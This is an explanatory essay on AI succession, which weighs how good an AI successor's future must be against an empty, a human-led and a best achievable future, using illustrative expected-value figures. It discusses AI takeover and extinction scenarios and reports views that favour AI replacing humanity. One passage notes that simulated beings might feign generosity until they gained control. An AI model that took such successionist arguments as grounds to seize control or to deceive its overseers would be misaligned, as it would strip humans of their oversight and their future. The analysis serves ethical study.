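# How Good Must an AI Successor Be? Judging AI Succession Against the Human-Led Future

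## What AI succession is and why its standard is disputed

AI succession occurs when lasting control over civilisation's development passes from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans survive. An AI successor would settle the large questions that governments, markets and cultures settle now, such as which beings come into existence and what happens to the resources of the solar system and beyond. Some technologists hope for this. Others expect it without liking it, and most people who hear of the idea probably find it repellent.

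People disagree about AI succession partly over facts, such as what advanced AI systems would want, and partly over the standard, meaning how good the successor's future would have to be before anyone should accept it. One person may settle for a future that is better than none, while another may want one as good as humans would otherwise have made, or clearly better. People who never state their standard can argue for a long time without finding out where they differ.

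### Control, consent and survival

The word "lasting" in the definition excludes cases where people can take control back. A country that lets AI systems run its power grid, set its interest rates and draft its laws has not undergone succession so long as its people can take those jobs back. Having AI that does what humans want (researchers call such AI "aligned") is not succession either, however capable the AI is, because humans keep the final say. This can be hard to judge in practice, because a government might keep the legal right to switch off a system that the country can no longer live without. If nobody could actually use that right, control has passed to the AI.

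AI succession can happen through a handover, a takeover or drift. In a handover, sometimes called a "handoff", humans deliberately choose succession. In a takeover, someone seizes control without the consent of those who held it. Either an AI or a human group using AI could do this, but a takeover that leaves a human in charge, such as a general's coup with an army of obedient robots, is not AI succession. In drift, people delegate one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back, and no single moment counts as a choice or a seizure.

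Transformed humans are an awkward case. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects to the label journalists use for people who welcome succession. Torres argues that many people who reject AI successionism still want "posthumans" to supplant the biological species, as long as these are altered humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. The complaint about the label seems fair, but it matters less for the question of control. In a human-led future, humans, or successors they later choose, keep the final say, so people who decided after long thought to become something else would still be on the human-led path.

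AI succession can occur without human extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. In the future he described, humans are alive and perhaps comfortable, but they have permanently lost control.

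Humanity could also go extinct without being succeeded. If an engineered virus killed every human being next month, today's AI systems would soon stop too, because they depend on people to keep the power stations running. Any discussion of the future should include this kind of extinction. The introduction to an extract from Stock (2026), *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, points out that human extinction has likelier causes than a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). The same source suggests that a superintelligence might leave humans alive because it could find them useful.

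### From "mind children" to the "worthy successor"

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would outgrow their parents. The metaphor makes succession sound natural, because most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist respected for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), makes a blunter case. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as holding that succession is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist. But inevitability is an odd reason to welcome succession. Even if succession were certain, people would still have to decide which AI should succeed them, and for that they would need a way to tell a good successor from a bad one.

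The best-known episode in the debate is a quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, though its details are uncertain. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified in April 2026 that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 and that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the word as meaning that Musk cares more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

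Musk was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $150 billion at the time, and he had often told the story before. The year is also uncertain, since *The control key* (2023) places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Another witness, the physicist Max Tegmark, supports the gist. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Tegmark recalled Page arguing at a party for Musk in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. So there is decent evidence for Page's general view, but much less for the remark about extinction.

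Musk's position has since become less clear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post of 5 October 2026 in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post could also mean that humans launch the superintelligence and live on beside it, with or without power of their own.

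In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned the dispute into a research question by asking which AIs would be good successors even if they didn't do what humans wanted. He made the standard explicit by comparing control by such an AI with a gamble that carried some risk of extinction. He thought hardly anyone had worked on the question, and guessed that it might be the most important one in moral philosophy at the time.

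He was wary of the family metaphor. People who expect to be happy with whatever their AI descendants do are thinking of children, he argued, when they could just as accurately think of corporations. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxy in pursuit of profit, or some garbled version of that goal, might be worth nothing. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, by contrast, argues that many people assume a future under unaligned AI would have little value because they picture a "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The evidence for this explanation is a Twitter poll, which is weak support and can at most show why people hold the view. Still, it is reasonable to warn against judging all possible successors by such an absurd example.

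Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humanity that people would want it to take over. Sigal Samuel attended his invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that now carries it, and to consider whether another torch might carry it further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would not mind if humans died out, because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text.

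It is hard to say how many people think this way. Samuel denies that the view is fringe and notes that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the gathering. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, says that few people would have humans step aside, but that those who would hold positions of great influence. Both may be right. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since one of the speakers, former member of Congress Brad Carson, said that AI should stay a tool.

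*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why successionist ideas might spread among the people who build AI. Those who believe their work could end humanity feel a painful tension, which they can ease by seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir and themselves as heroes for building it. This explanation is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't settle whether AI is the rightful heir.

### Moral patients and good aims

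Two questions about a possible AI successor are easy to confuse: whether it matters morally how the AI's own life goes, and whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake. Philosophers often approach this idea through the concept of a welfare subject, which Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes as, roughly, a being whose life can go better or worse for it. Mogensen finds it plausible that being a welfare subject is enough for moral standing, but asks whether it is also necessary, since some of what people owe each other looks more like respect than promoting welfare. Much of the recent discussion is about whether a welfare subject must be conscious, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that subject.

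None of this settles whether an AI's aims are good. An AI might suffer when people thwart it and want only to make a stored number as large as possible. Torturing it would be wrong, but giving it the galaxy would be a terrible idea, because it would convert the galaxy into machinery for storing the number. Another system might have no inner life, yet want other beings to flourish and be good at bringing this about. Nobody could wrong that system, but it might make a good steward.

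Christiano insisted on this separation and thought that the aims matter more for the long-run future, because a ruler's aims shape everything that comes afterwards, while its welfare is that of one life among many. (This difference in importance shrinks if the successor fills the universe with copies of itself, since their lives then make up most of what exists.) He worried that kind people would go from "we should care how AIs fare" to "we should be happy with whatever AIs choose", and that companies would soon be able to build AIs that excel at attracting sympathy. One can want the future to contain vast numbers of happy AIs and still want humans to decide, with time to think, which ones.

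Lists of what a successor would need tend to mix the two questions. The list in *Should The Future Be Human?* includes consciousness, separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and a life with art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Consciousness matters mostly for whether anyone would be there to benefit, while curiosity and art matter for what the successors would do with the world.

### Terms from ethics

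People usually compare unpredictable futures by their expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A future with a 50% chance of being worth 100 and a 50% chance of being worth −20 has an expected value of 40. These numbers, and all those that follow, are illustrative.

Ethicists disagree about what goes into the value of an outcome, above all when the choice affects who will exist.

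- On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. An extra life that is worth living makes the world better, whoever lives it.
- On critical-level views, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold above zero. One subtracts that threshold from each life's welfare before adding up.
- On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. In the common versions, the happiness of beings who would otherwise never have existed gives no reason to create them.

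The value of a succession can differ greatly between these views. Suppose a successor creates a million beings with a welfare of 2 each. On the total view, this adds 2 million to the value of the world. With a critical level of 3, each life counts as 2 − 3 = −1, so the same act makes the world worse by 1 million. On a typical person-affecting view, the new lives don't count in favour of creating them, and the value of the succession depends on how it affects people who exist anyway.

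### Three bars

A baseline is the alternative future to which the successor's future is compared. A bar is how good the successor's future must be, relative to that baseline, for succession to be acceptable. The net-positive bar requires only that the successor's future be better than an empty one. The parity bar requires it to be at least as good in expectation as the human-led future, and the superiority bar requires it to be better than the human-led future by a clear margin.

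Suppose an AI gains control and fills a few hundred star systems with conscious, mildly contented minds. They never suffer, but they have no friendships or curiosity and are much alike. The AI leaves the rest of the galaxy unused. Let an empty future be worth 0 and this one 10. Suppose also that the human-led future has a 70% chance of being worth 90 and a 30% chance of being worth −10, so its expected value is 63 − 3 = 60. If superiority requires a margin of 20 over that, the threshold is 80. The successor meets the net-positive standard but falls 50 short of parity and 70 short of superiority. An AI worth 65 would reach parity but not superiority.

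So two people can agree on every fact about this successor and still disagree about whether to accept it. They can also agree on the bar but disagree about how much the human-led future is worth. Someone pessimistic enough to value that future at 5 will conclude that the dull successor reaches parity. People can even dispute whether the successor clears the lowest bar, because its mildly contented lives might fall below a critical level, which would make a future full of them worse than an empty one.

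Some people's views fit none of the bars neatly. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. This is consistent with the parity bar, which falls almost to the net-positive bar when the human-led future is almost certain to be empty. But the essay also rejects "better" as a reason to choose an AI successor, and prefers a future in which actual human descendants spread over the planets more slowly and with less total value. On this view, no AI successor could score high enough while humanity still had a decent chance of its own.

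## Three baselines: an empty future, the expected human future and the best achievable future

To judge whether an AI successor is good enough, we need a baseline to compare it with. People who argue about AI succession use three, often without saying which.

- The empty future is one in which neither humans nor any successor does anything with Earth or the stars, so it contains no lives, good or bad. It fits the decision of a doomed species that can leave behind either a successor or nothing.
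- The expected human-led future is the human-led future at its expected value, with the chance of catastrophe included. It fits the decision of people who could either hand over control or keep it.
- The best achievable future is the best one that anyone could bring about from here, given the laws of physics and the resources within reach. It fits decisions about what to aim for.

### A scale from 0 to 100

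These baselines can be compared on a scale where the empty future is 0 and the best achievable future is 100. A future worth 20 is as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of the best achievable future and an 80% chance of the empty one. The scale extends below 0 because a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one.

The value of the expected human-led future, H, depends on whether humans avoid catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other loss from which they can't recover:

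H = p·h + (1 − p)·u

Here p is the chance that humans avoid catastrophe, h is the value of the future if they do, and u is its value if they don't. With p = 0.8, h = 10 and u = 0, H = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

An h of 10 means that humanity, even if it survives, achieves only a tenth of what was possible. Estimates of h vary widely, and guesses by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* would put the default future without a handover below 1.

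On the illustrative numbers, a successor's future must be worth more than 0 to meet the net-positive bar and at least 8 to meet the parity bar. If a clear margin means 4 points, the superiority bar is 12. A future worth 3 meets only the net-positive bar, while one worth 9 also meets the parity bar. A future worth 15 meets all three but still falls 85% short of the best achievable future.

The successor's value is also an average, which can make parity easier to reach than it looks. Suppose engineers build an AI with a 10% chance of creating a future worth 90 and a 90% chance of creating nothing of value. Its expected value is 9, narrowly above that of a humanity with an 80% chance of a modestly good future, so it reaches parity as defined. Many people would refuse that trade, and they may be right to, but they would be either rejecting the averaging or asking for more than parity.

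### What would happen if people refused

When people decide whether to accept a successor, the right baseline is what would actually happen if they refused it, because a choice can only be judged against its alternatives. An operation that leaves a patient with a permanent limp is a good idea if she would otherwise die. But if she would otherwise recover within a week, it is a terrible idea, and the surgeon can't defend it by pointing out that a limp is better than death.

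The empty future is therefore the right baseline only when humanity is otherwise lost. The formula for H already covers that case, because H falls towards u as p falls towards zero. The parity bar falls with H, so emergencies don't need a separate, lower standard.

| What would happen if people refused | p | h | u | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans would probably avoid catastrophe | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
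| Humans would have an even chance | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Humans would almost certainly be lost | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Humans would probably avoid catastrophe, but failure would bring vast suffering | 0.8 | 10 | −20 | 4 |

The last row shows that the value of the human-led future depends on how bad failure would be, as well as how likely it is. If u were below −40 in that row, H would be negative, and parity would be easier to meet than the net-positive bar.

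Refusing a successor might not leave humans in charge for good. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people probably can't keep making the important decisions over very long periods, because AIs will be so much more capable. On this view, a handover "must only beat the alternative", which is the future civilisation would otherwise drift into, and that may include a careless succession later.

Suppose refusal had a 50% chance of leading to lasting human control, worth 10; a 30% chance of unplanned AI control, worth 2; and a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0. The baseline would then be 5 + 0.6 + 0 = 5.6 instead of 8. Someone who expects humans to stay in charge should keep the higher figure. The two sides disagree about the facts, but both can accept the same rule for choosing a baseline.

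Under this rule, people can predict what others will do, but they can't treat their own bad choices as fixed. Suppose a government could cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% by signing a treaty, but would rather not sign. It can't use the 20% risk to justify handing control to an AI worth 8.5, because signing would raise H to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The rule also excludes lopsided comparisons, such as one between humanity at its wisest and a paperclip maximiser.

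### Successors as insurance against extinction

*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) proposes that humanity should leave behind humanoid robots if people can't move to another planet in time to escape irreversible climate change or the continued spread of incurable viruses. Some robots would imitate particular people, as the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* learns to imitate a sick girl in case she dies. A machine-learning system would help choose which people to copy and which human traits to pass on.

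The robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that a world of such robots would keep only part of the human world's value, but argue that human extinction without them would destroy all of it. The robots might treat one another well and preserve human knowledge. They might even restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until something like humans appeared again.

For a species that is certain to die, an empty future is the right baseline. A world worth 2 is better than an empty one worth 0, even if the human-led future would have been worth more, because that future is no longer available.

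But the proposal involves two decisions with different baselines. The first is whether to use a great deal of money and talent to build the robots, perhaps decades before they are switched on. Humanity still has a chance at that point, so the baseline is the human-led future, including whatever else people could do with the money and talent. The second is whether to switch the robots on while the last humans are dying, and its baseline is the empty future. Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal requires the first decision too. They assume that the threat develops slowly, and say that humanity could use successors against a sudden catastrophe only if it had prepared them in advance.

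Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the robots as an insurance policy and objects that planning for them means accepting extinction too quickly. The same resources might do more good if people used them to prevent the catastrophe. Lavazza and Vilaça partly anticipated this objection, arguing that even a superintelligence isn't all-powerful and that people might be unable to carry out its remedies worldwide in time. This is a good reply if the catastrophe can no longer be stopped, but it doesn't help people decide how to divide a budget between prevention and robots decades earlier.

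Suppose the robot programme has an even chance of working and would produce a world worth 2, compared with 10 for the human future. With a 20% risk of extinction, the programme adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 to the expected value of the future. Reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The robots are therefore the better use of the budget only if spending it on prevention would reduce the risk by less than two points. Erler qualifies the objection, accepting that it could be irresponsible to plan only for success.

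He also doubts that a world of unconscious robots would be worth anything. He thinks few people would extend their lives if they had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, even if they became brilliant pianists in that state. He imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, take science and culture further than ever with no conscious being there to notice. If he is right, the robots' world is worth about 0 rather than 2, so it has no value as insurance.

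The best reply is probably that the robots could bring back conscious beings. Even a 10% chance of restarting a civilisation worth 10 would have an expected value of 1. Erler suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI, whose value would be less doubtful.

The empty baseline is wrong when the successor causes human extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a superintelligence that wiped out humanity might itself be a kind of "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Erler doubts that such an AI would have the qualities they want. It might, for example, give everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

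Even if an AI-led future turned out fairly pleasant, the AI would still be responsible for destroying the human-led future. It couldn't justify this by saying that its future is better than an empty one, just as an arsonist can't justify burning down a house by saying that the shed he built in its place is better than ashes.

Lavazza and Vilaça also hope that a network of finished successors could stop a rogue superintelligence. Erler points out that if people had friendly AI that powerful, they would expect it to save humanity too. Humanity would then survive, and the baseline would return to H.

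### Christiano's simulated civilisation

Christiano also thinks of an unaligned successor as a fallback, but he sets a far higher standard than "better than nothing". He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the human-led future that follows from building an aligned AI is worth h, the gamble is worth 0.9 × h + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9h.

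On the illustrative scale, where h is 10, a successor must therefore be worth more than 9. This is slightly above the parity bar of 8, because Christiano's gamble is safer than the 80% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe assumed there. If that chance were 90%, his threshold would equal the parity bar.

To show that some unaligned AI could qualify, he describes a scheme that he admits is implausible. People simulate Earth and let evolution run, restarting if necessary, until it produces an intelligent civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than humanity's, the simulators show it the real world and give it control. Nobody designed these simulated beings to do what humans want, so they are unaligned AIs, but they are also much like another humanity.

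Christiano's argument for giving them control starts from the golden rule, since humans would want the same chance if they were in the simulation. If every civilisation followed the scheme, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to take the 10% risk.

Selfish civilisations would undermine this by accepting other civilisations' worlds while keeping their own. He therefore adds a test under which the simulators would hand over their world only to beings who would do the same in their position. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times the resources.

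The test may be the weakest part of the scheme. The simulators would have to predict how an alien society behaves when it is about to build its own AI, a moment they could not simulate in full. Beings who suspected they were in a simulation might also pretend to be generous until they had control. Christiano accepts that his argument depends on how well the simulators can read intentions.

Let q be the chance that the simulated civilisation avoids a catastrophe of its own, and let r be the value of its future if it does, as a fraction of h. If we leave the golden rule aside and count a catastrophe as worth 0, the exchange is worthwhile when q × r is greater than 0.9. If the simulated civilisation faced the same 10% risk as humanity, q would be 0.9, so its future would have to be better than humanity's.

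So Christiano's argument works only if these beings are safer than humans, which he thinks they probably would be. Because they run on computers, an ecological disaster wouldn't wipe them out, and they wouldn't think much more slowly than any AI they built. If this raised q to 0.98, r would still have to be above about 0.92. Their future would have to be nearly as good as the one humans would make, which is a demanding standard for an AI that didn't evolve in a world like Earth.

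Christiano didn't expect unaligned AI in general to do this well. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment, though he thought more reflection might move the figure to 0% or above 90%. A quarter of h is 2.5 on the illustrative scale, which easily clears the net-positive bar but is far below 9. He would have preferred an aligned AI even to one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI leaves people time to think before they do anything irreversible.

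### Whether an empty future would be empty

Putting human extinction at 0 assumes that nobody else ever uses Earth or the stars. Lavazza and Vilaça note that some value would remain if other sentient animals survived, and that these animals might evolve into self-conscious beings. Aliens could also use the stars. If an alien civilisation would one day reach the same stars, a successor that gets there first replaces whatever the aliens would have done with them.

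Suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region humanity could have reached, and that they would do about as well there as a surviving humanity, whose future is worth 10. If humans died out and left no successor, the region would have an expected value of 5. A successor worth 3 would then be better than a region that stays empty for ever, but worse than Earth producing no spacefaring civilisation. A successor that was worth nothing and took every star it could reach would do more harm than a nuclear war that killed everyone but left the stars for any aliens to settle.

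This raises the net-positive bar from 0 to 5, because that bar is now measured against what would actually follow extinction. The parity bar rises only from 8 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, because humanity has only a 20% chance of leaving the region to the aliens. It would rise even less if some of the catastrophes in that 20% were AI takeovers, since an expanding AI would also keep the aliens out.

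It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, because nobody knows whether there are aliens close enough to matter or what they would be like. Their values might resemble ours because they too would have evolved and had to learn to live together, whereas an AI with garbled goals would come from a very different process. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single known civilisation. If aliens turned out to be cruel, a successor that kept them out would deserve credit for it.

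The usual definition of existential risk doesn't settle which baseline to use either. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He adds that humankind as a whole is imperilled in such a case. This addition makes no difference when the threat is an asteroid. But an AI that killed every human being and then settled the galaxy would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life, so it could destroy humankind without meeting the quoted definition.

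Whether the AI's rule was an existential catastrophe would then depend on whether it had curtailed the potential of Earth-originating life, and Bostrom's definition doesn't include a baseline for measuring this. Compared with the best achievable future, an AI worth 9 has drastically curtailed that potential. But so has a surviving humanity worth 10, so this baseline would make humanity's ordinary survival an existential catastrophe too. Compared with the expected human-led future, worth 8, the same AI has curtailed nothing.

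In later work, Bostrom refers to the potential for "desirable" development. That word excludes a galaxy of paperclips, but people still have to decide how much desirable development is enough.

### What the best achievable future is good for

The best achievable future is most useful for setting aims, because it shows how much room there is for improvement. With p = 0.8 and h = 10, removing all risk of catastrophe would raise H from 8 to 10. Doubling the value of a surviving humanity's future, from 10 to 20, would raise H from 8 to 16. This second gain is four times as large, though these figures don't measure how easy it would be to achieve. People who compare the future only with extinction may overlook it. This baseline is also useful to engineers designing a possible successor, since an AI that only reached parity would still waste most of the value achievable in the universe.

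The best achievable future works badly as a test of whether to permit succession, partly because people can't agree on which future is best. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics. If the way to maximise total welfare is to create huge numbers of barely happy lives, then the ideal world on a critical-level view might have only around 1% of the value possible on the total view. The ideal world on the total view, meanwhile, might be actively bad on a critical-level view. Anyone who insisted on the best achievable future would have to resolve this dispute before permitting any succession.

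Even if everyone agreed on the best achievable future, worth 100 in the running example, refusing a successor wouldn't bring it about. It would bring about the human-led future, which is worth 8. Nobody, including humans, can meet a standard of 100, but someone will still steer civilisation. A rule that rejected every successor below that standard would turn away an AI whose future is worth 60 and leave humans in charge.

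The opposite mistake is to treat humanity's shortfall as a reason to favor the AI. If the best achievable future is worth 100, a surviving humanity worth 10 wastes 90% of what was possible, which is a good reason to look for something better. But an AI worth 3 would be a worse outcome, since it wastes 97%.

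## How good the human-led future can be expected to be

The parity bar equals the value of the human-led future. A successor worth 9 reaches parity if the human-led future is worth 8, but falls far short if that future is worth 30. Nobody can measure this value, and few people have tried to estimate it. Some of the most detailed attempts come from philosophers at the research organisation Forethought, who expect that a humanity that avoids catastrophe will achieve, on average, at most about a tenth of the value it could have achieved.

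### Surviving and Flourishing

In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) splits the value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future (roughly, what people would achieve if things went exceptionally well). Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future. In the formula for H, Surviving is p, Flourishing is h, and u is zero.

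MacAskill's own views are close to Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%, and he uses 80% and 10% for illustration. These values make H equal to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would add only 2. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead add 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would add as much as eliminating all risk of catastrophe.

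In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Phil Trammell give a range of estimates they find reasonable. The table adds the 80% and 10% example to that range, and its parity bar is the product of the first two columns.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Parity bar (H) | Gain from perfecting Flourishing, relative to perfecting Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 32.5 | 1.9 times |
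| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75 | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99 | 9,801 times |

MacAskill and Trammell use the last column to argue that making good futures better deserves far more effort. The third column matters more for judging a successor. The parity bar varies more than thirtyfold and is lowest in the row where humanity is safest. Nearly all of this variation comes from Flourishing.

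This is a problem because the evidence about Flourishing is weaker than the evidence about Surviving, for which there are at least forecasts. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill cites a 4% risk of human extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risks this century. Estimates of Flourishing rest on philosophical arguments about what would make a future good and whether people would aim at it.

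Multiplying the average chance of avoiding catastrophe by the average Flourishing can also give the wrong H. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%. If it is badly run, the figures are 38% and 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average Flourishing is 10%, so multiplying the averages gives an H of 8 again. But the well-run world is also more likely to avoid catastrophe, so the correct H is (0.98 × 19 + 0.62 × 1) ÷ 2, or about 9.6.

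The same example also matters for people who see a handover as an escape from disaster. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9. A world that needs rescuing probably has a low h as well as a low p, so the parity bar there is lower than a low p alone would make it.

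### Takeover as near-total loss

MacAskill counts an AI takeover as a failure to survive if a valueless superintelligence disempowers humanity, even without causing extinction. MacAskill and Trammell concede that, on many views, a misaligned takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, so they count any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. If unaligned AIs could recover a quarter of the lost value, as Paul Christiano guesses, such a takeover would be worth 2.5 where h is 10. That is 25 times the threshold, so humanity would have "survived" it under a literal reading of the definition.

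Treating misaligned takeover as a near-total loss hardly affects the parity bar. If every catastrophe in MacAskill's 20% were a takeover worth 2.5, H would rise only from 8 to 8.5. But it matters a great deal for judging successors, because it already assumes that the AI would be a bad one. Citing the model as evidence that AI succession would be terrible would therefore be circular.

Flourishing is also not quite the same as h, because it includes futures that humans don't lead. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems settled on the right moral view and acted on it. If half of all surviving futures were human-led and worth 6, and the other half were AI-run and worth 14, Flourishing would be 10% but h would be 6.

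### How moral errors multiply

MacAskill's low figure for Flourishing starts from the argument of *No Easy Eutopia*, which defines a "eutopia" as a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. The paper describes a world where a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, science advances, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this world could miss most of the value that was possible, through errors its inhabitants might never notice, even though most people would probably think it about as good as a future can get.

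Humans might get population ethics wrong. On the total view, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a future confined to the solar system, so a hundred billion happy people living here would achieve almost none of the possible value. Humans might also own conscious software and leave it far worse off than it could have been. Or they could make the opposite mistake and give votes to digital minds, which then multiply until they outvote everyone else. On views that give special weight to human values, that would lose almost all of the future's value.

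Other errors concern what makes a life go well. People might fill space with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, when those things matter, or devote everything to friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. They might also let whoever reaches the stars first keep them, which could leave a tiny group to decide how most of the universe is used. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers, but they worry that there is often no safe option, because whatever people choose will be a disaster on some reasonable moral view.

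These losses compound if the value of a future is the product of several factors. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 for each of happiness, freedom, variety and use of resources, but 0.1 for its treatment of digital minds. The average score is 0.74, but the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model that multiplies five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand is worth about 0.48, so the average future is about 6.5% as good, which is close to MacAskill's estimate of Flourishing. The match is weak evidence for that estimate, because nobody knows how many factors there are, and the same calculation gives about 15% with three factors and 2% with ten.

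It is also unclear whether one bad score ruins all the good ones, though for some factors it seems to. If value requires consciousness, a galaxy of brilliant machines that feel nothing doesn't become better by being large. But a billion happy people who lead similar lives seem to have most of what matters, even if more variety would be better. To the extent that goods add up instead of multiplying, the future in the example is worth closer to 0.74 than to 0.07.

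The toy model also treats the factors as independent, and they may not be, since a thoughtful society might well get many questions right together. Suppose each of the five factors is either 0.9 or 0.1, with even odds. If they are independent, the average future is again worth about 0.03. But if a society gets either all five right or all five wrong, it has an even chance of a future worth 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. The average is then about 0.30, nearly ten times as high.

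Moorhouse and MacAskill also measure value by lotteries, so the pleasant world is worth less than 50 only if a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that world for certain. Many people will find that hard to accept. Someone who thinks the certainty is better has what they call an "easygoing" view, and for that person h could easily be above 50. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy". For instance, if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use almost all reachable resources in a very specific way.

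### Wrongs that past societies didn't notice

The philosopher Evan Williams gives a historical reason to expect such errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite his article *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. In a passage quoted by Bentham's Bulldog, Williams challenges readers to name one society other than their own that did not systematically oppress people over race, sex, religion or birth, start unnecessary wars and routinely torture prisoners, and he doubts that there is one. It often wasn't obvious at the time that such practices were wrong, sometimes not even to the victims. It would be suspicious if the present generation were the first exception.

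The argument makes it likely that people today are doing something terrible without realising it, and it applies to their descendants too. It is much weaker evidence about the future's value, because a society can commit grave wrongs and still be far better than nothing. Ancient Athens kept slaves, but few people would prefer that Attica had been uninhabited. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that they use "moral catastrophe" differently from Williams, to mean a large loss of value whether or not anyone did wrong.

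The historical record doesn't rule out improvement either, since people did abolish slavery across most of the world. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such progress will continue by itself. People judge history by today's values, so it was bound to look like progress. This also weakens Williams's argument a little, because people whose values have changed will condemn their ancestors whether or not the ancestors were wrong. Much past progress also came from victims who protested and organised, which chickens can't do and neither can digital minds designed never to complain.

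### Whether reflection and trade could recover the loss

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it well enough. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether future people would aim at a near-best future.

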